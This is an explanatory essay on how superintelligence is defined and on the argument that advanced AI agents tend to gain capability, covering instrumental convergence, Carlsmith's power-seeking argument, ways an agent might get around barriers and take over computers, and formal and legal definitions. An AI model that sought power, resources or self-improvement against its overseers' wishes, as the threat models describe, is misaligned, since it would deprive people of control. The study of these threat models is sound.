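# Superintelligence: how it is defined, and whether advanced agents tend to gain capability over time

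## The claim and its parts

A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about exactly how capable a machine must be to qualify. Many of them argue that an advanced agent, whether already superintelligent or on the way there, will tend to become more capable over time if nothing restrains it. It might improve its own software, collect money and computing power, or keep the skills it learns while working. It would have reason to do these things whatever its makers built it for, because more capability helps with almost any task.

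The claim is only that advanced agents "tend to" gain capability, so a single agent that stays the same does not refute it. The phrase "that nothing restrains" allows many exceptions, perhaps too many. A constraint, in the broad sense, is anything in an agent's goals or its surroundings that makes gaining capability impossible, not worthwhile or unwanted. If an agent counts as constrained just because it fails to gain capability, the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. It becomes informative only when someone specifies which constraints a given agent lacks. "Advanced" is loose too, deliberately. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, uses the word as a placeholder for systems powerful enough to need special safety methods and to matter on the scale of world events.

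### Origins and use

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and dates the first account of a mechanism for this to the statistician I. J. Good in 1959. In a better-known passage from 1965, reprinted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks would design still better machines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, added a motive, arguing that systems with almost any goal would have reason to improve themselves and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some goals are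 useful steps towards so many others that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined this thesis with Good's argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a diagram of the book's central argument, includes instrumental convergence as one of several premises leading to the conclusion that the extinction of human civilization is a plausible default outcome.

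Much of the field now takes the thesis as a starting point. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes it as foundational to discussion of alignment and cites nine works from 2023 to 2025 as examples. *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance proposal, also relies on the thesis but states it inconsistently. It says in one sentence that capable systems "might" develop such goals, and in another that the goals appear in advanced systems "regardless of final objectives". Much of the dispute is about the difference between these two claims.

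People also rely on different parts of the claim. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a six-premise argument based on the incentive to gain power. He estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070, and in May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10 per cent. His argument does not require an agent that can modify itself, and he gives little weight to runaway self-improvement, so someone who rejects Good's intelligence explosion could still share his worry.

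### The terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. Carlsmith's model case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then makes it. He also counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, because it uses a model of the game to pick moves that lead to a win. A thermostat does not qualify, because it has no model of what its switching will do. Language models are harder to classify. One that writes an excellent business plan on request has produced a plan, but it is an agent only if it chose its output to bring about some outcome. Carlsmith considers a lack of clarity about such concepts one of the most likely ways for arguments of this kind to mislead, and he is right to worry, since everything that follows is about agents.

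A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The machine might well seek boats and cameras, but only because they would help it count.

Capability is how well a system can bring about outcomes across tasks, and it has two parts. Competence is what the system can do with a fixed amount of computing power, tools and access. Resources are the computing power, money, tools, copies of itself, access and influence that it can use. Two chess programs on identical laptops differ only in competence. If the weaker one runs in a data centre instead, it may start to win solely because it has more resources.

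Power is an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals from its current situation. A traveller with a thousand dollars in cash has more power than one who has just spent a thousand dollars on a ticket to Lima, unless Lima is the only place either of them wants to go. Unlike competence, power also depends on circumstances. A brilliant strategist locked in a cell is just as competent as before but has hardly any power.

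### Growth by the agent and growth by its developers

AI "becoming more capable" can mean that an agent gains competence, that an agent gains resources, or that a company releases a better model. An agent can increase its own competence or resources, but the company is responsible for a new release, and the older model may have played no part in it.

The standard illustration of growing competence is the chess-playing robot in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient or speeds up its learning, it plays better in every later game. Present-day systems can improve in more modest ways. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the underlying model from the harness, meaning the memory, workflows, skills and tools around it. An agent can improve through lasting changes to either. They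 count a correction as improvement only if something carries over to the next task, so an agent that merely fixes a mistake in its own draft has not become more competent.

An agent can gain resources in mundane ways. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes an agent that moves its processing to the cloud because its old hardware slows every operation. The move gives the agent more computing power but no new knowledge.

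The best-known measurements of AI progress track the models that developers release. *How to Count AIs* cites a March 2025 finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the length of tasks AI agents complete half the time had been doubling about every seven months, with later data suggesting four months. Each point in this trend is a different model that people trained and released, so the trend does not show that any one agent gained capability. It would look the same if no model had ever acted to improve itself. The distinction is less clear when companies use their models to write the code and run the experiments behind the next generation. Even then, a model that helps build its successor because an engineer assigned it the work differs from one that does so as a means to its own ends.

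### The argument in five steps

For growth that an agent brings about itself, the argument runs as follows.

1. More capability would help the agent with its goals, for most of the goals it might have.
2. The agent recognises this.
3. It has the means to gain more.
4. The gain outweighs the cost and the risk.
5. Gains make further gains easier.

The first four steps are enough to explain a single gain. Growth can continue without the fifth as long as the other four hold at each new level, but it may well slow as the easy gains run out. With the fifth step, growth can drive further growth. The steps also have to hold jointly. If each of the first four has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 66 per cent. Critics attack different steps, so an answer to one critic may not address another's objection.

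*Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, a forum post, accepts that intelligent systems tend to learn with experience, but raises doubts about whether they also tend to become more like agents, choosing more of their actions for their consequences. The post suggests that Omohundro's argument assumes a system that is already rational enough for the argument to apply.

Step 1 is a claim about what is useful to an agent, and it can be true even if the agent doesn't realize it. Bostrom acknowledged that it has exceptions. For example, an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) tests the reasoning in four ways, one of which concerns the messiness of human motives. Others have tried to give the step a mathematical basis, with theorems meant to show that artificial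 agents are likely to seek power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems.

AlphaGo is a case where the first step holds but the second fails. The program would presumably play better with more processors, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it cannot form a plan to obtain them. It lacks what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A planner has this if it could answer a question such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person can, and if it uses the same knowledge when it plans. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds the requirement that the search for plans must reach the option in question. An agent might know that extra computing power would help and still never consider a plan for getting it.

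The third step, means, depends partly on access. A system that can only answer questions may be an agent, but it has no obvious way to rent a server. Time also matters. Carlsmith points out that an agent that must finish a coding task within ten minutes may be unable to benefit from breaking into other computers, however useful they would be. Omohundro doubted that barriers would hold for long against a truly intelligent system, which would treat them as problems to solve. For instance, if it could not alter its own code, it might build a second program to do the altered computation. His argument depends on the agent already being clever enough to get around the barrier, so it is weaker against restrictions on a system at an earlier stage.

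The fourth step is the one that older discussions tended to pass over. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that extra resources could be useful to a system whatever its final goal, and deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power, since much depends on the system and on the limits within which it works. Carlsmith makes the objection precise, and partly against himself, for he thinks some of his earlier work left the idea too vague. His subject is the gaining of power in ways that people did not intend, and his example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. Money would be useful to her. Whether she has good reason to steal it depends on her other options too, and the comparison fits into one inequality. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt succeeds, *S* the value of success to the agent, *F* the value of failure, *c*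 whatever the agent dislikes about the things it must do along the way, and *B* the value of the best course that involves no such attempt. The attempt is worth making only if

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *c* > *B*.

Suppose the agent values success at 100, failure at 0 and the ordinary course at 90, and has no qualms about the method. It has some incentive to try, because success is worth more than the ordinary course, but it should hold back unless it is more than 90 per cent sure of succeeding.

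Much of the classic literature avoids this calculation by assuming an agent so far ahead of everyone else that it could easily take over the world in many different ways. Then *p* is close to 1, failure hardly matters, and the agent can choose a method it doesn't object to, so even a slight preference for success is enough to satisfy the fourth step. Carlsmith finds such an advantage disturbingly plausible if AI advances very fast, but far from certain. The step is also easy to satisfy when the agent risks almost nothing, as when it saves a useful script for later with its user's permission. It is most doubtful between these extremes, where the gain is large, someone would object to it, and the agent might fail.

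Step 5 contains Good's idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment, describes the process as growth through cognitive reinvestment, in which an agent uses part of its ability to increase that ability. Arbital places the threshold for an explosion at the point where each amount *x* of self-improvement triggers more than *x* of further self-improvement, and this continues for a while. An agent that only gets better at its ordinary work does not meet this condition. Liu and colleagues distinguish the agent from the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes, and note that a system may produce better and better agents while the improver stays the same. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* gives the example of forks, where most of the value comes from having a handle with prongs on the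 end, and no designer, however intelligent, could make them twice as good.

### Growth without an agent that seeks it

Capability can also rise where no agent pursues it, because something outside the agents selects for it. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting it towards higher scores, and keep the versions that score best. Competition has a similar effect after release. If a hundred software agents planned delivery routes, and customers renewed their contracts only with the best planners, the average agent in use would be more competent after a few rounds, even if no individual agent had changed. AI Impacts argues more generally that differences in the success of AI systems can determine which kinds become common. Yudkowsky and Bagiński argue in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* that practical ways of producing a powerful agent tend to put it under strong pressure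 to perform, and that a powerful agent would be likely to put itself under such pressure as well. Either source of pressure would be enough for their conclusion.

Selection makes steps 2 to 4 unnecessary, since the agents need not recognise, plan or weigh anything. It also avoids some of the constraints that would stop an agent from acting on its own. An agent with no interest in becoming more capable can still be replaced by one that is more capable. But selection favours whatever the people selecting reward, which need not be every kind of capability or the single-minded pursuit of a goal. Horses, as AI Impacts observes, are only weakly goal-directed, and they are plausibly worth far more to their owners than horses that zealously pursued some objective.

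## Definitions that compare machines with humans

Most definitions of superintelligence compare machines with people. Each has to specify which people a machine must outperform, at which tasks and by how much, and the definitions vary widely on all three. Machines of late 2026 arguably meet the loosest definitions, while one of the strictest requires a machine to outperform an entire research field and do in one year what would take the field ten. The thesis that advanced agents tend to gain capability doesn't depend on any of these thresholds, because it is about the direction of growth. But anyone who predicts that the growth will end in superintelligence needs a threshold, and so does a legislator who wants to ban building it.

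### Better than any single person

Most other definitions derive from Good's 1965 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine". As Arbital's *Superintelligent* quotes it, such a machine can "far surpass" even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. This standard is demanding because, although it compares the machine with individual people, the machine must surpass every one of them. It must beat the best number theorist at number theory and the best diplomat at diplomacy, though nobody is the best in the world at both. The comparison is in effect with a composite person who has the top specialist's skill in each field. The definition does not specify how large a margin "far" requires.

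The definition also requires more than Good's own argument does. He needed only a machine that could design better machines, and one that excelled at this would start his intelligence explosion even if it were very bad at diplomacy.

In a 1998 paper, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, presumably to show that he meant more than calculation. The word "practically" allows the machine a few weak spots, which Good's definition did not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined it as an intellect whose cognitive performance is "greatly" above that of humans in virtually all domains of interest. This definition doesn't mention the best brains, but he presumably still had them in mind, since the book is about machines that might outmanoeuvre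 everyone.

The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom estimated that a copy of a human mind running ten thousand times as fast as a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields, and it does best on problems that divide easily into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. A word like "greatly" does not distinguish an advantage in speed from one in quality. People could reproduce the work of a mind that was only faster than theirs if they had enough time, but extra time might not help them match a mind of higher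 quality, just as a chimpanzee would not prove a theorem if it had a thousand years. Bostrom thought that a machine with any of these advantages could in time develop the others, so the distinction matters most at the beginning.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks. *Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades such machines on five levels, mostly by their rank among skilled adults. An "expert" system performs at the ninetieth percentile or better. A system at the top level, artificial superintelligence, outperforms every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Ranks are easier to check than words like "far", but they don't measure the size of a lead. A program that narrowly beats the world chess champion has the same rank among humans as one that never loses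 to anybody.

### The ladder and the efficiency test

On Arbital, Yudkowsky grades a machine's performance separately in each domain. A machine is subhuman if it performs worse than most humans, and par-human if it performs about as well as most. It is weakly superhuman if it always beats most humans and beats all humans most of the time. It is strongly superhuman if it beats all humans by a significant margin, and optimal if no better performance is possible. A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

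The clause about optimal performance fixes a small defect in the older definitions. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, so no machine can far surpass people at it, and Good's definition, read literally, excludes every possible machine. Players in a real game have many options beyond the moves its rules allow, and Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win might sabotage its opponent.

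People can't easily judge how far a machine's abilities exceed their own. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* offers a test that doesn't require measuring this gap. An agent is efficient relative to a group of people if it never makes a real error that they can systematically predict. The test applies separately to beliefs and to actions.

A superintelligence is epistemically efficient if people cannot predict how its estimates will be wrong. It may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but nobody should be able to say beforehand that its estimate will be 10 per cent too low, because any reasoning that led a person to that correction would also have been available to the machine. The idea is modelled on a heavily traded stock market, whose prices are often wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably predict in which direction.

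Instrumental efficiency concerns strategies. Let *U* be the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. Let π₀ be the policy the agent chooses, and let E[*U* | π₀] be the utility it can expect from that policy. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to humans if

E[*U* | π₀] ≥ E[*U* | π₁]

for every policy π₁ that any human can think of, given the options the agent has. The measure is the agent's own preferences, so an efficient agent can have dreadful aims. It merely pursues them without blunders that people could have pointed out.

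The test is mainly useful for rejecting bad predictions. Suppose someone argues that a machine built to make paperclips would do X, and a listener sees that Y would produce more paperclips. If the machine is efficient, it probably will not do X. It may not do Y either, since there could be a better option that neither person has thought of. If it does X, then Y probably has a hidden flaw or X has a hidden merit.

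Whether a program counts as efficient depends on who is looking for its mistakes. An ordinary player will never recognise an error in a modern chess program's play, so the program is efficient relative to that player. Arbital declined to say that it is also efficient relative to grandmasters with hours to think, and held that instrumentally efficient agents were unknown outside very limited domains.

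Companies fail the test, although people sometimes call them superintelligences. Share prices often jump when a company dismisses a chief executive whose mistakes outsiders had noticed for years, which means outsiders could see a better strategy than the company's. Bostrom had excluded companies in 1998 because he thought they were too loosely integrated to count as single intellects, and worse than one person at many things, such as holding a conversation.

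One reader objected in a comment on the Arbital entry that hardly any argument about superintelligence needs to assume efficiency. The reader argued that a machine's danger and economic value don't change abruptly when it becomes smarter than people in every way, so efficiency is sufficient for many interesting consequences but necessary for almost none. The person who replied agreed that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires, but defended it as a short answer to people who expect a very capable AI to overlook something obvious. Both points seem right. Efficiency is a useful assumption when reasoning about a hypothetical agent, but a poor test of whether a real one is dangerous, because a real agent could do great harm while still making a few mistakes that people can predict.

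This standard is also stricter than superhuman performance on average. A weather forecaster could beat every rival over a year and still overestimate the rain every Tuesday. Another commenter tried to prove that a superintelligence would meet the standard anyway. The proof assumes that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about, and that it beats humans at predicting its own errors. It concludes that the superintelligence would find and correct any error a human could find. This follows only if "beats" means "does at least as well in every single instance". A machine could be far better than people at finding its own errors overall and still miss one that somebody else catches.

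### A margin with a number

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, needed milestones that could go into a quantitative model, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore says how large some of the margins must be. Its milestones compare machines with different people at each stage:

- An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a company that is trying to build AGI.
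- A Superhuman AI Researcher can automate the whole of AI research and development, with judgement about what to try next that matches the top human researcher's.
- A Superintelligent AI Researcher is ahead of that top researcher by twice the distance between the top researcher and the median one.
- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
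- An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Chess ratings show how the last rule would work. Suppose the median professional has a rating of 2500 and the best player 2850. The gap is 350 points, so the threshold is twice that above the best player, or 3550. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 700 points higher than an opponent should take about 98 per cent of the points in a match, which is a reasonable meaning for "greatly exceeds".

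On other tasks, the rule can set an impossible bar. If the median professional takes ten hours over a job and the best takes two, the gap is eight hours, and a machine that beat the best by twice that gap would have to finish fourteen hours before it started. Ratios give a sensible answer. The best professional is five times as fast as the median, so the machine should be five times five, or twenty-five, times as fast as the best and finish in just under five minutes. The rule gives a definite bar only after someone has chosen a scale, and nobody has a good one for wisdom or diplomacy. The bar also depends on how much professionals differ, so a tiny lead is enough where they all perform about equally well.

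In a comment on its forecasts, the AI Futures Project places the Automated Coder milestone at the point where an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This practical test is easier to imagine checking than a comparison of abilities, but a company may meet it before AI can fully replace its engineers. The company might prefer to keep the AI because it does most of the work, yet still badly need its engineers for the rest.

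### Better than tens of thousands of experts

The definitions so far leave open whether a superintelligence must outperform people working together. A system that could outthink any single physicist might still do worse than all physicists combined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires artificial superintelligence (ASI) to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. It uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median individual on most cognitive tasks. AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold do not qualify as either because each is superhuman in only one domain.

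They illustrate the threshold with an imaginary contest between a machine and tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts. The experts spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. The machine must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Against twenty thousand experts, it would have to surpass 200,000 person-years of work within a year. The group is about as large as a whole specialised research field or a big corporation, and it can organise itself as it likes. On problems where a crowd would only get in the way, the group's result is whatever its best member can do alone.

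Comparing an ASI with a group of humans, rather than an individual, also avoids having to decide what counts as one machine. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, much as one language model serves many users at once. It would be odd to count all the copies together but compare them with one human at a time.

The definition limits people to the tools of 2010 because human ability keeps rising. A mathematician with textbooks and a computer can do more than an equally gifted one without them, so a machine that outperforms humans in one decade might not outperform them in the next, even if the machine hasn't changed. AI is also a tool, so people asked to match an ASI at any task could in principle build an ASI and have it do the task. By that standard, no machine would ever be superhuman. Limiting the imaginary experts to 2010 tools prevents this as long as they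 could not build an ASI within their ten years. Genewein and colleagues say the experts could not, and the actual decade after 2010 supports this, since a large and growing research field was still well short of ASI when it ended.

They also considered a definition that needs no fixed date. Under this "human obsolescence" test, a system is superintelligent when it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. If *g*(*S*) is the system's general performance and *g*(*S* + *H*) its performance with human help, the condition is

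*g*(*S* + *H*) ≈ *g*(*S*).

Under this definition, a machine is superintelligent only if people can add nothing to what it does, whatever tools they bring. Genewein and colleagues rejected it for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one, because a machine could surpass an entire research field and still do better with people's help, particularly if AI keeps making those people more capable. Second, they thought it wrongly suggests that people would be obsolete. Even if people could contribute no more thinking, they would still be needed to use the machine for things that people find worthwhile. The second reason is an objection to the definition's name. The first is more serious, because a definition that requires people to add nothing would exclude machines that had surpassed every human institution.

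The chosen bar is also hard to test, because in most fields nobody can gather tens of thousands of experts and have them work under the conditions of 2010 for a decade. It is also so high that it leaves a wide gap below it. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system with expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks, but no better than that on any of them, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence as well, because no human is an expert in everything. They place such a system between their AGI and their ASI but don't name it. Exactly where the lines fall matters less to them because they see intelligence as a continuum, which they describe using the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of average performance over all computable tasks.

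### Bans and an executive order

The threshold for superintelligence matters more once crossing it has legal consequences. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described superintelligence as AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. The vagueness of "significantly" does no harm in a petition, and it probably helped people who disagree about much else to sign the same text. A regulator would have more trouble with the definition,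 because it describes a finished machine and the regulator has to decide whether a company may start building one.

A bill in the United States Congress sets a lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Because matching humans is enough, the definition is closer to what most researchers call AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that superintelligence generally means something beyond AGI. An alternative clause covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, however its skills compare with those of humans. The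 bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. A low threshold suits a ban, since a law that took effect only once a machine could outthink everybody would come late. But the summary does not specify which humans are the standard, so a court would have to decide what counts as "human" performance, and its decision would change what the law forbids.

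On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directs US federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the change covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not existing statutes, regulations and contracts. Trump had said at the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to the former. Before the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*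 that the new name was already a technical term.

Until Congress enacts a new legal definition, the order uses the definition of AI in federal law: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This definition doesn't compare machines with people, so a program that recommends films and a spam filter both count as "Super Intelligence". Readers therefore can't infer how capable a system is from the use of "super intelligence" in a federal document after September 2026. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose wording for the new definition, a period that ended on 28 November 2026. In *AI by any other name?*, Jennifer Dickey warns organisations to expect "SI" in federal documents and "AI" in statutes, contracts and state law.

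### The strongest models of late 2026

Whether actual machines meet these definitions depends on particular words in them, and the evidence is mixed. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical results that AI systems achieved in 2026. One is a proof that a solution of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Another is a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Both were well-known open problems that specialists had failed to solve. Genewein and colleagues also list a 500,000-line software project that AI translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

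The other evidence comes from paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the agent still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

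The table applies each definition to both kinds of evidence. It favors the machines by treating them as a single system, although OpenAI produced the Navier–Stokes proof and Anthropic's model earned the freelance score.

| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | Margin | Late-2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Every individual | All intellectual activities | "Far" | Missed |
| Bostrom (2014) | Humans, presumably the best | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" | Missed |
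| Yudkowsky's ladder | All humans | All cognitive domains | Significant, or optimal performance | Missed |
| Efficiency test | All of humanity | All domains | No error that people can predict | Missed |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every individual | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any lead | Missed |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | Missed |
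| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder | A company's coding staff | Coding | Able to replace them | Undecidable from outside |
| AI Futures Project, superintelligence | The best humans | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the distance from median professional to best | Missed |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | The median individual | Most cognitive tasks | Rough parity | Undecidable on this evidence |
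| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks | Better, and about ten times faster | Missed; undecidable for mathematics alone |
| Human obsolescence | A large group helping the machine | General performance | People add almost nothing | Missed |
| Sanders and Casar | Unspecified | A broad range | Parity | Met on a loose reading |
| Executive Order 14434 | None | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | None | Met |

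Nearly every "missed" in the table comes from the breadth of the definition. A machine that has to outperform people at virtually everything falls short if competent people do better in even one large area, such as freelance work, however many proofs the machine produces. It also misses the higher bars, because a machine that cannot match one freelancer on a project cannot match a collective that could hire that freelancer. It fails the human obsolescence test too, because adding the professional to the team would improve the result.

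The freelance score is weaker evidence that models fall short of the lower thresholds. A second professional of equal skill would not score 100 per cent on the index either, because judges would sometimes prefer the first one's work, so 41.3 per cent may be nearer to parity than it looks. Most people also could not complete most of these projects to a professional standard, so a machine that manages two in five may already be well ahead of the median human. Genewein and colleagues described current models as not yet general enough for AGI, and they may be right, but the Remote Labor Index cannot show it. Whether current models meet the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill also depends on which humans they are compared with. They plausibly match typical adults across a broad range of tasks, but not the best people in each field.

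In mathematics, even the comparison with experts using the tools of 2010 is no longer far-fetched. Mathematicians had those tools and much longer than ten years, and did not settle these questions. But tens of thousands of them never worked full-time on one conjecture under a common plan, so it is impossible to know what they would have found.

None of the definitions specifies how much computing power the machine may use, even though capability includes resources as well as competence. Genewein and colleagues note that the most striking results of 2026 were very expensive, and they estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion would cost about $250,000 six years later. A model that doesn't meet a definition on an ordinary budget might therefore meet it some years later without having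 changed, because its owner could afford to run more copies for longer.

The argument about growth depends little on how broad these definitions are. Arbital advises writers to name the particular ability that causes a problem, since most alignment problems should appear well before full superintelligence. An agent seeking more capability has to be good at the tasks that bring it, such as improving software, earning money or finding weaknesses in computer systems. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has already found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system that let a user with limited rights gain more control of a machine. An agent with that skill could take over computers it has no permission to use, even if it did poorly on the freelance projects.

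## Definitions by formula and by effect on the world

The Legg-Hutter score gives every possible agent a number between 0 and 1 without using humans as the standard. In principle, an agent's score would rise as it became more capable. Other definitions are based on how much a machine could change the world rather than on its intelligence. Both approaches help specify what advanced agents are supposed to gain over time, though critics doubt that a single number can capture it.

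### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything the agent has seen and done. An environment μ is anything that responds to actions with observations and numerical rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The rewards define the goal, since the agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The sum runs over every computable environment, meaning every one a program could simulate.

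The total reward in each environment can never exceed 1, so the schedule of rewards in each environment determines how much later rewards count. Without a cap, that would have to be chosen separately, and the choice can change which agent is better. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds of exploring and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to about 900.

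*K*(μ), the complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

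Three environments show how the sum works. In the first, pulling a lever always earns a reward. In the second, the agent earns a reward whenever its move differs from its previous one. The third is chess. The figures below are invented, and a real program for chess would be far longer than ten bits.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
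| Lever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Alternation | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.001 | 0.141 |

The learner scores 144 times as high as the specialist, although it can't play chess. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score for the same reason the specialist does. Perfect chess would add only 0.001 to the learner's score, so an agent could master something people find very hard and barely raise its score.

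The score also need not change as an agent becomes much more competent over its life. An agent that starts out ignorant and learns quickly is still one fixed rule, and *V* already includes whatever it will earn once it has learned. Measuring that growth would require scoring the agent again from a later point, with its memories included. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that a fair comparison is between a trained language model and an ideal agent that has seen the same training data.

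### AIXI and the choice of machine

The ideal agent is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years before the score. By construction, no agent has a higher score. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and gives each one a starting probability in line with its weight in the formula. After every observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then considers every possible course of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It explores only when it expects the information to increase its reward.

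AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins a note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, and the questioner then shoots them. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and live. An agent scores well by making choices that are good on average, given what it could know.

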